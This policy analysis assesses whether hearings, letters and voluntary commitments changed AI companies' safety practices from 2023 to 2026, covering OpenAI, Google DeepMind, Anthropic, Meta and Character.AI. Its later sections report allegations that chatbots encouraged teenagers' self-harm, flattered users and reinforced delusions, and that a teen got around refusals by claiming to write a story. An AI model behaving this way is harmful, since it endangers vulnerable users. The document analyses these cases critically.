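The request about testing is a clear example of a non-binding legislative statement, but it could hardly have changed much, because the leading developers had promised the White House ten months earlier that they would test their models. No law defined the "industry standards", so developers could largely decide for themselves what they had to meet, and a senator would have struggled to show how a company had ignored the roadmap.

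The roadmap may even have reassured developers, because it showed how far Congress was from passing a law. In 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed licensing advanced models, and in April 2024 four other senators had proposed federal oversight of the largest models. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, Congress had fast-tracked none of these plans. Senator Mitt Romney, one of the four senators behind the April proposal, thought it unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

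The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but Congress had enacted fewer than 30, nearly half of them as parts of defence or spending laws.

Altman's position also changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call two years earlier for a licensing agency. The shift may reflect cynicism or a change of mind about where the danger lay. Either way, it suggests that a chief executive's agreement at a hearing is poor evidence of what the company will support once legislators have lost interest.

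### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Several had not signed the White House commitments, among them Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and Musk's xAI.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding in that each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

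Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit, so for these three the commitments mostly described existing practice. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, and xAI produced a draft the same month. Customer demand is a poor explanation for so many similar documents appearing around a deadline. This is the best evidence in this sequence that a request without penalties changed what companies did, though the request came from governments rather than legislators, and it produced documents, not necessarily changes to safeguards.

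*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The most common gaps included failing to quantify the risk a company would tolerate and failing to specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

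These percentages are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence of what companies did. A company could follow a weak framework faithfully or ignore a strong one, and readers can rarely tell from the text alone whether it follows the framework.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's strongest promises in the September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

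Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It had hoped that governments would follow its example with regulation, but little progress had been made at the federal level. It replaced the old promise with published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

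Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought the change understandable but worrying. He told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the developer, which happens mainly when rivals are not pausing. If rivals' progress is reason enough to drop the promise, it was never going to bind Anthropic in the situation it was written for.

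Anthropic's defenders can reply that publicly changing a policy is more honest than leaving in place a promise the company no longer intended to honour. That seems right, but it is little comfort to a legislator who had been relying on the promise, because Anthropic could withdraw it without asking anyone.

Voluntary commitments to publish are likely to outlast voluntary commitments to stop, because a shared expectation cannot keep rivals to a pause that each would gain by skipping. Under the White House text, law was eventually to replace the companies' promises. When no such law passed, the most burdensome promise was among the first the companies dropped.

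### Where the hearing fits

A senator might credit the May 2023 hearing with starting the process that led AI developers to adopt written safety frameworks. In this account, the hearing put licensing and testing on the national agenda, the companies then made promises to the White House, and other governments extended those promises at Seoul. By 2025 most leading developers had a written safety framework, and legislators in some places later made such frameworks compulsory.

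The later causal links are fairly strong. The Seoul commitments set a deadline, and companies that had no framework produced one. The link from the hearing to the July commitments is the weakest. Officials and companies were discussing an announcement before the hearing, and the commitments left out licensing, which senators had talked about most. I would guess that the companies would have signed something very similar if the subcommittee had never met, perhaps a little less urgently.

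A more sceptical account is that the companies wrote down what they already did, in the hope that later laws would require nothing more. OpenAI's testimony supports this, since it describes four of the July measures as existing practice. The scope of the commitments also supports it, since they did not cover any product then on sale. Altman's request for a licensing agency is harder to explain this way, because it went far beyond OpenAI's practice. He may have expected Congress to ignore it, or thought a licence would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI, but the public record cannot show his motives.

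The sceptical account also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively little to change in 2023. Meta and Amazon had no published framework when they signed at Seoul and had one nine months later, which is a real change even if the documents were weak. Writing down an existing practice is also useful. In May 2023, a senator who thought OpenAI had tested a model too hastily could only criticise it, but after the July commitments the senator could quote the company's own promise, as several legislators soon did.

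## Letters holding OpenAI and Google DeepMind to their own promises, 2024 and 2025

Five American senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it had kept its promises about safeguards, and 60 British parliamentarians asked Google DeepMind the same in August 2025. Because the companies had already made these promises, the legislators did not have to explain why the companies should build the safeguards, as they would have for new ones.

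### What OpenAI had changed before the senators wrote

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who broke the agreements would lose the shares they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI sent former employees a memo releasing them from these terms.

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In June, current and former employees of AI companies publicly called for the freedom to warn outsiders about risks. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date. It also reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial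 markets, about the exit agreements.

Three letters from Congress followed. On July 22, Senator Brian Schatz, three other Democrats and an independent sent Sam Altman a letter with 12 questions and footnotes citing the press reports (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote on August 1 about the exit agreements (Grassley, 2024). A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked for documents on whistleblowing and safety reviews (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

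OpenAI answered the five senators on July 31, almost two weeks before their deadline.

| Request | Who asked, and when | What OpenAI said | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop enforcing agreements not to criticise OpenAI | Five senators, July 22; Grassley, August 1 | It had voided them, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other | Memo in May, before the letters; second notice and new documents in July |
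| Don't stop critics from selling their shares | Five senators, July 22 | It had never cancelled anyone's vested shares | No visible change |
| Give staff a safe way to raise concerns | Five senators, July 22; Warren and Trahan, August 8 | It had an anonymous hotline | Hotline opened in March or April, before the letters |
| Honour the 20% computing pledge | Five senators, July 22 | It was upholding the pledge | No change that outsiders can check |
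| Let the government test the next model before release | Five senators, July 22 | It was moving towards an agreement | Agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on August 29 |

The exit agreements are the clearest success in the table, but most of the credit belongs to reporters and employees. OpenAI had released its former staff two months before the senators asked. The second notice and the new documents may have been a response to Congress, because Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on July 19 and again on July 29. But OpenAI dated these steps only to "July", and the SEC complaint explains them at least as well. The SEC can fine a company for silencing whistleblowers, while Grassley, then the senior minority member of the Budget Committee, could not issue a subpoena.

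OpenAI's answer to the senators' question about shares missed the point. A private company's shares are hard to sell except at occasional events that the company arranges, so an employee whom OpenAI excluded from those events would keep the shares but might be unable to sell them. The senators explicitly mentioned these events, but OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's shares, which that question had not asked about.

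OpenAI opened its hotline before the letters, in either March or April 2024. The company told the senators it was March, but its current whistleblowing policy gives April. The discrepancy is harmless, but it is a reason not to treat a company's letter to Congress as a precise record.

### The 20% pledge

The senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI had pledged much less in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years.

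The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and then used 1,500 over the next four years. Safety research would get 20 units, or 1.3% of the total, under the actual pledge and 300 units under the senators' version.

One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's Superalignment team never learned whether the pledged computing power would come in equal shares each year or mostly in the fourth year. All the sources agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time the senators wrote, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*.

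Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was still upholding the pledge, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He added that the pledge had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is partly fair, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for work on controlling superintelligent AI, while Kwon's letter referred to "AI safety", which could also cover stopping an existing chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

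So OpenAI reassured the senators about a looser promise than the one it had made, and gave them no figures to check it with. On the outcome scale, this response counts as words only. It is also very hard to prove OpenAI wrong, because the four years run until July 2027 and a company that has done little so far could still say it plans to do most of the work at the end.

### Testing before release

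The five senators asked OpenAI to commit to giving US government agencies its next major model before release. According to Warren and Trahan, OpenAI had said by August 8 that it was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. The institute announced the agreement on August 29, less than six weeks after the senators' letter.

The timing and content of OpenAI's agreement with the institute both fit the request. But Anthropic, which had received none of these letters, reached the same kind of agreement, and the institute announced the two together. That suggests the institute was the main cause. It had presumably been negotiating with both companies for some time, and the letters may have made OpenAI a little more eager to finish.

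Warren and Trahan also asked whether the institute could delay or stop a release. It had no legal power to do so. Government testers could tell OpenAI about a problem they found in a model, but OpenAI would decide what to do about it.

OpenAI had more to fear from its own staff than from Congress, which was still far from passing an AI law. Staff could resign, talk to reporters or complain to the SEC. In September, former employee Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee about having "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself. But Saunders had already signed the employees' open letter in June, so the testimony isn't evidence that the senators' letters freed anyone to speak.

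### Google DeepMind's late safety report

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, Google promised to be open about how it tests its models and whether governments take part. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was an early chance to see whether Google would keep that promise.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes available to anyone, without a safety report |
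| April 3 | 9 | A Google manager explains that the release is "experimental" |
| April 16 | 22 | Google publishes a short model card, its usual safety document, which does not mention outside testers |
| April 28 | 34 | Google adds 17 pages of test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| June 27 | 94 | Google updates the model card again, around the time it issues a longer technical report |
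| August 29 | 157 | Parliamentarians publish their letter |

Journalists noticed the missing report within days. Fortune (2025) pointed out on April 9 that Google had also promised the White House reports on its major new models. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had examined the model.

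In July, a member of Parliament asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected companies "to stand by their agreements" but did not assess whether Google had (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

PauseAI, a campaign group, produced the August letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories from the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the governments and outside groups that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

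In April, the manager in charge of Gemini said that Google had tested the model before release and would publish a model card when the experimental phase ended. That was a weak excuse, since Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users. By August, Google had changed its defence. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that UK government testers and others had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

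The letter did lead to some new information. TIME, which had an advance copy, questioned Google, and Google finally named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of its outside testers. Google also admitted that it had given the model to the UK institute only after the public release. This was more damaging than anything in the letter, because it meant the institute could not have found a dangerous ability before the model was released. The delay did not clearly break the Seoul text, which called for outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

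### How promptly later reports came

Google's record has improved a good deal since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date the company last updated each card. If that date matches the release date, the card was public by the end of release day.

| Model | Public release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later, with detailed results after 34 |
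| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 (paying subscribers) | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Same day |

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also published a separate report on severe risks, which The Stack, a technology news site, linked to in its article on the launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for three kinds of misuse: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, hacking, and harmful manipulation. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had not mentioned outside testing.

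Publishing a report on release day counts as a safeguard because the developer has to finish its tests and write them up before the launch. Google's practice has therefore reached the fourth step of the scale, an implemented safeguard. It is hard to credit the parliamentarians with this, however, because the card for Deep Think came out on time four weeks before they published their letter. Journalists had also been criticising Google since April, and binding rules were arriving. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers in September. Google published a new version of its safety framework on September 22, but that was only three and a half weeks after the letter, so the revision was probably well under way before the letter appeared.

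The request to name the testers, which only the parliamentarians and a few others were pressing, was less successful. After the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that Google still had not named the outside groups. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a research partnership with the UK institute. The partnership brings the two closer together, but it does not amount to disclosing who tested a particular model and when.

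There have also been lapses. Early in 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think that scored much higher on benchmarks, but at first it published no safety results. When critics asked, Google said its framework did not require a new assessment for the upgrade, but that it had done extra tests and would share them.

The release of Gemini 4 Argon exposed a gap in the parliamentarians' first request. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30. Google first gave it to selected cybersecurity specialists, without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). General release and the safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came 13 days later. A definition of deployment based on public access would not cover those 13 days, although outsiders were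 already using a less restricted version than the public would get.

### What a reply costs

OpenAI took nine days to answer the five senators. If writing the reply took a few lawyers and managers a week, it might have cost $50,000. By comparison, if a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing, giving safety research a full 20% of that computing would cost $1 billion a year.

These figures are invented, but they show why so many letters lead only to a reply. In the threat model, a company facing a law that would cost it $100 million should spend $50,000 on a polite letter if the letter lowers the chance of the law by just 0.05 percentage points. It should not spend $1 billion on computing to avoid that law, even if the law is otherwise certain to pass.

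The requests these companies met were fairly easy to meet. Releasing former staff from a promise of silence has almost no downside for a company except embarrassment. A safety report mostly describes tests the company says it has already done, though finishing it on time could delay a launch by a few days. Giving a government early access takes some engineers' time and creates a small risk of leaks. The computing pledge was the most expensive to keep, and OpenAI offered only statements about it.

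A company's reply can be used against it later. Kwon's letter repeated OpenAI's 20% pledge, so anyone who can show in 2027 that OpenAI missed it will have two broken statements to quote. Legislators would get more from these replies if they insisted on a number, by asking what percentage the company devoted last quarter, and of what. That question is harder to answer with a reassurance, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

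### Specific promises and visible breaches

Campaigners often assume that a letter works best when the company made a specific promise and everyone can see that it broke it. The evidence from these two cases is more awkward:

| Promise or practice | Specific? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | Only on the surface | No | A reassurance |
| Exit agreements | No earlier promise to cite | Yes, once staff leaked the documents | OpenAI changed them before the letters |
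| Prompt safety reports | Fairly | Yes, on release day | Google became prompt, starting before the letter |
| Saying whether governments test a model | Yes | Yes | An answer to a journalist, but outside testers still unnamed for Gemini 3 Pro |

Whether outsiders can see what a company does seems to matter more than how specific its promise is. OpenAI had made no precise promise about its exit agreements, but it changed them quickly because former employees could show reporters the contracts. The 20% pledge looked specific, but nobody outside the company could measure what the number referred to. Even a clear promise and a visible breach did not get Google to name its testers routinely.

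It is also harder to credit the letters with any change when a breach is public. Journalists can see that a safety report is missing too, and in both cases they complained before legislators did. Legislators might contribute more when a breach is hidden, because they can ask for documents that a reporter cannot easily get. Warren and Trahan tried this when they asked for every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety review, though OpenAI was free to ignore them.

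### Whether scrutiny teaches companies to promise less

A company that never signed the Seoul commitments could not have received the parliamentarians' letter. If promises bring trouble, sensible lawyers will advise companies to make fewer, or to word them so loosely that nobody can show a breach.

Google and OpenAI each formally kept their promises but narrowed the set of models they applied to. Google had promised the White House a report for each major new model. In May 2025, after a month of criticism, its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) stated that a detailed technical report would appear once per model family, after general release. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune warned that Google might stop publishing results for specialised versions of its models, which can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying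 it was "not a frontier model".

But these examples don't show that legislators caused the narrowing. Companies have commercial reasons to ship quickly and publish little, and both statements came before the British letter. Since the letter, Google has published longer safety reports and two new versions of its framework, the opposite of what the objection implies. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it mainly blamed competition.

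It may also be acceptable for companies to make fewer promises. Suppose they make ten promises and keep three when nobody checks. If checking leads them to make only six but keep four, the public is better off. That conclusion changes if the promises they stop making are the important ones, and they will probably drop the expensive ones first.

A better-founded worry is that legislators scrutinise the wrong companies. When the parliamentarians wrote to Google about a late report, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby (DeepMind has its headquarters in London). That is understandable for a small campaign group, but a company in California could conclude that publishing late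 brings more criticism than not publishing. Legislators could avoid this by sending the same questions on the same day to every frontier developer, including those that have promised nothing.

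## Hearings on chatbots and children, 2025 and 2026

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots had encouraged their sons to hurt themselves. Two of the boys had died. Within ten weeks, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had barred under-18s from its main product. These changes went further than any that followed the letters to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about their broken promises. But the companies also faced lawsuits and scrutiny from a federal regulator and state attorneys general, all of which could do them more damage than a subcommittee could.

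### From Meta's rulebook to Character.AI's ban

In April 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about press reports that its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn later said they had received nothing of value in reply, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript: US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (2025). That August, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which said a bot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta did delete those passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It left other passages that Reuters had questioned, and would not share the new version.

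Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry on August 15. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked for every draft of the rules, Meta's safety reviews and the names of the people who had changed the policy, but he did not ask Meta to adopt a safeguard.

On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. The same day, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls "soon" and admitted that the chatbot's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised the controls within a month and said that it had begun work on tools for families earlier in the year.

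The FTC then issued compulsory orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children.

| Date in 2025 | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Reuters questions Meta | Meta deletes passages from its rules |
| August 15 | Hawley opens his inquiry into Meta | |
| August 26 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
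| August 29 | | Meta says it is retraining its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers |
| September 5 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware warn OpenAI | |
| September 11 | The FTC orders seven companies to provide information | |
| September 16 | Senate hearing; another family sues Character.AI | OpenAI announces age prediction |
| September 18 | Hawley demands documents from five companies | |
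| September 29 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts its companion chatbot law | |
| October 28 | Hawley and Blumenthal announce a bill to bar companion chatbots for minors | |
| October 29 | | Character.AI announces its ban, effective November 25 |

### What the parents and senators wanted

Hawley had invited Meta and other companies to the hearing, but none came. Three of the five witnesses were parents suing Character.AI or OpenAI, so the hearing also publicised their lawsuits.

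Senator Katie Britt asked each witness to name one thing that companies or Congress should do. Megan Garcia, whose son had used Character.AI, wanted age checks to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and wanted a chatbot with some built-in sense that suicide is bad. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors". Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted, among other things, regular reminders that a chatbot is not human.

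The senators mostly wanted to make it easier to sue the companies. Richard Durbin said, "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," and Hawley doubted that the companies would change until they faced a jury. Two days later, Hawley made another request for information, demanding records from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), a release from his office.

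Senators also proposed several bills in September and October. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* describes one from Senator Jon Husted that would require companion chatbots to verify users' ages and get parents' consent. A bill from Durbin and Hawley would make AI companies liable under product safety laws, though the Trump administration was unlikely to approve of it, according to Roll Call. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of October 28 went furthest, banning companion chatbots for minors.

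California acted faster, with a law in force since January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI where users might be misled, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many of these chatbots away from children.

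### Whether the safeguards worked

The companies had promised most of their changes before the hearing.

| Safeguard | Announced | In effect | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's retraining on self-harm and romance | Before the hearing | Unclear | Dangerous answers the night before the hearing |
| OpenAI's retraining on users in distress | Before the hearing | October 2025 | Progress on suicide, failures on other conditions |
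| OpenAI's parental controls | Before the hearing | September 29, 2025 | Helpful if families use them, easy to get around |
| OpenAI's age prediction | On the morning of the hearing | January 20, 2026 | Some adults treated as teenagers; success in finding teenagers unknown |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Six weeks after the hearing | November 25, 2025 | In force, with doubts about the age check |

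Meta's record is the weakest. Torney testified that Meta AI was still giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before the hearing, more than two weeks after Meta had said it was retraining its chatbots. In the group's earlier tests, only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. When the group shared its results, only Meta's crisis communications staff got in touch. Retraining takes time, so the failures that night don't prove that Meta did nothing, but they are why its change is rated only as announced, the third step of the outcome scale.

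OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 65 to 80% fewer responses fell short of what the company wanted after retraining. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where it could. Torney credited the companies with safety improvements in suicide prevention but found systematic failures on eating disorders, psychosis and several other conditions. The companies had apparently done most about suicide, the harm they had been sued over.

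The parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Torney called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement. Less than a month later, his organisation, Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It pointed out that the controls work only if parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get the teenager's agreement. A determined teenager can also get around them easily.

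The same group had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" before the parental controls existed, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The later rating does not mean that the controls made ChatGPT more dangerous, since testers may have tried different things. Despite the disappointing results, the controls meet the criteria for the top of the outcome scale because they are still running after 14 months and outsiders have tested them.

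Before age prediction, a child could enter a false birthday. ChatGPT now estimates a user's age without relying on parents, using the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, their patterns of use and their stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When it is unsure, it applies the teenage restrictions, which include limits on sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm.

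Soon after the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version. Mistaking teenagers for adults is the more important error, and outsiders know less about it. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky were still asking, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who were logged out or had lied about their age. Age prediction is an implemented safeguard, which is the fourth step, but it has not yet lasted a year.

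Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells parents that under-18s have been unable to have open-ended chats on Character.AI since November 25, 2025. This supports the fourth step, but it doesn't show whether a 15-year-old can get around the ban by passing for 18, the worry raised in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

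After the hearing, Senator Chris Coons asked Torney what obstacles researchers faced in independent testing. Torney (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record* that the companies' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for safety testing.

### Why OpenAI started predicting ages

OpenAI announced age prediction hours before the parents testified. Hawley said sarcastically that the announcement had "just coincidentally" come out that morning. He was probably right to be suspicious, because a company that knows a hearing is coming has good reason to announce something beforehand. But the announcement cannot have been a response to the testimony, and OpenAI did not release the system until four months later.

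The content of *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) fits the Raines' lawsuit better than it fits the hearing. Garcia wanted all under-18s off chatbots, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep them as users of a restricted version. The post also made the unusually specific promise that ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing. Press accounts of the Raines' complaint had already described how Adam got past the chatbot's refusals by saying he was writing a story.

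OpenAI was also under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. As a Delaware nonprofit based in California, it had to satisfy both of them to restructure its business. They met its lawyers in early September and then wrote to its board. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they described the restructuring plan as "subject to review". According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, their letter also said that safety "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", a power that individual senators do not have.

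On September 23, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman and by the steps OpenAI had taken (Bloomberg Government, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). When OpenAI launched the parental controls six days later, it thanked policymakers for their input and named only the two attorneys general (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). OpenAI had a reason to flatter them while they reviewed its plans, but it also had a reason to flatter Hawley, whom it didn't name.

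OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because a company that can tell adults from children can sell adults things it would not let children see. Altman wrote in his post that adults who wanted flirtatious conversation should get it. In October he linked age checks to a planned adult mode with "erotica for verified adults", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will now try to predict your age to protect young users*. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the January launch came as the company prepared to allow adult content.

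Social media platforms had begun stricter age checks before the hearing, which suggests that the whole industry was already moving in this direction. The hearing probably determined when OpenAI announced age prediction, but there is little sign that it led OpenAI to build it.

### Why Character.AI gave up its teenage users

Legislators are more likely to have influenced Character.AI's ban. The company announced it six weeks after the hearing and one day after Hawley and Blumenthal announced their bill. One day is too short to plan such a change, so the bill could have influenced the ban only if the company had heard that it was coming or had expected something like it since the hearing.

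Character.AI's ban closely matched what Torney had asked for and what the bill would have required. Both called for no AI companions for minors, and the company stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California's new law demanded much less, and a firm that wanted only to look responsive could have added a break reminder. About 10% of the company's 20 million users, or some two million people, would leave the app because of the ban, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

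Lawsuits explain the ban nearly as well. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors the day Garcia sued in October 2024. Another suit, over the death of a 13-year-old, was filed on the day of the hearing. More teenagers on the app meant more possible plaintiffs, so a ban reduces the risk of further suits whatever Congress does. The company had also received the FTC's order only weeks before the ban.

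Character.AI did not mention Congress when it explained its ban on under-18s talking to its chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Chief executive Karandeep Anand said the company would eventually have made the change anyway, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). That claim is hard to test because "eventually" gives no date. The company was also defending wrongful-death suits, so it had little to gain from admitting that outsiders forced it to remove a dangerous feature.

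OpenAI and Meta faced the same hearing and the same proposed ban, but neither stopped minors from talking to its chatbots that autumn, so pressure from Congress was not enough by itself to make a company do so. Character.AI differed in that companionship was its whole business and it was already defending lawsuits from several families.

The best evidence that the senators influenced Character.AI comes from the year before the ban. When the company faced only lawsuits, it added filters on sexual content. It moved to a ban only after Congress had taken up the subject. The number of lawsuits had also grown by then, which may also explain the change. Still, it seems more likely than not that legislators affected how far the company went. If so, the threat of a law probably mattered more than anything said at the hearing, as it did for the video game makers in 1993.

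### The states return in 2026

In December 2025, a coalition of attorneys general from 42 states wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, urging them to protect vulnerable users. On June 12, 2026, the same coalition served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The coalition demanded records on how ChatGPT keeps people engaged, how it treats minors and older people, and its "sycophancy", or tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Florida had sued OpenAI earlier that month, naming Altman personally.

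On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to users who say they are under 18 or whom its system estimates to be. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists new alerts to parents about eating disorders, a rule against encouraging emotional dependence, and published tests of how its models behave with under-18s. Common Sense Media had found failures on eating disorders nine months earlier. The new alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, a limit that was also the main weakness of the original controls.

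Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders for stronger protections. Some also want limits on self-improving AI, a demand mostly unrelated to children.

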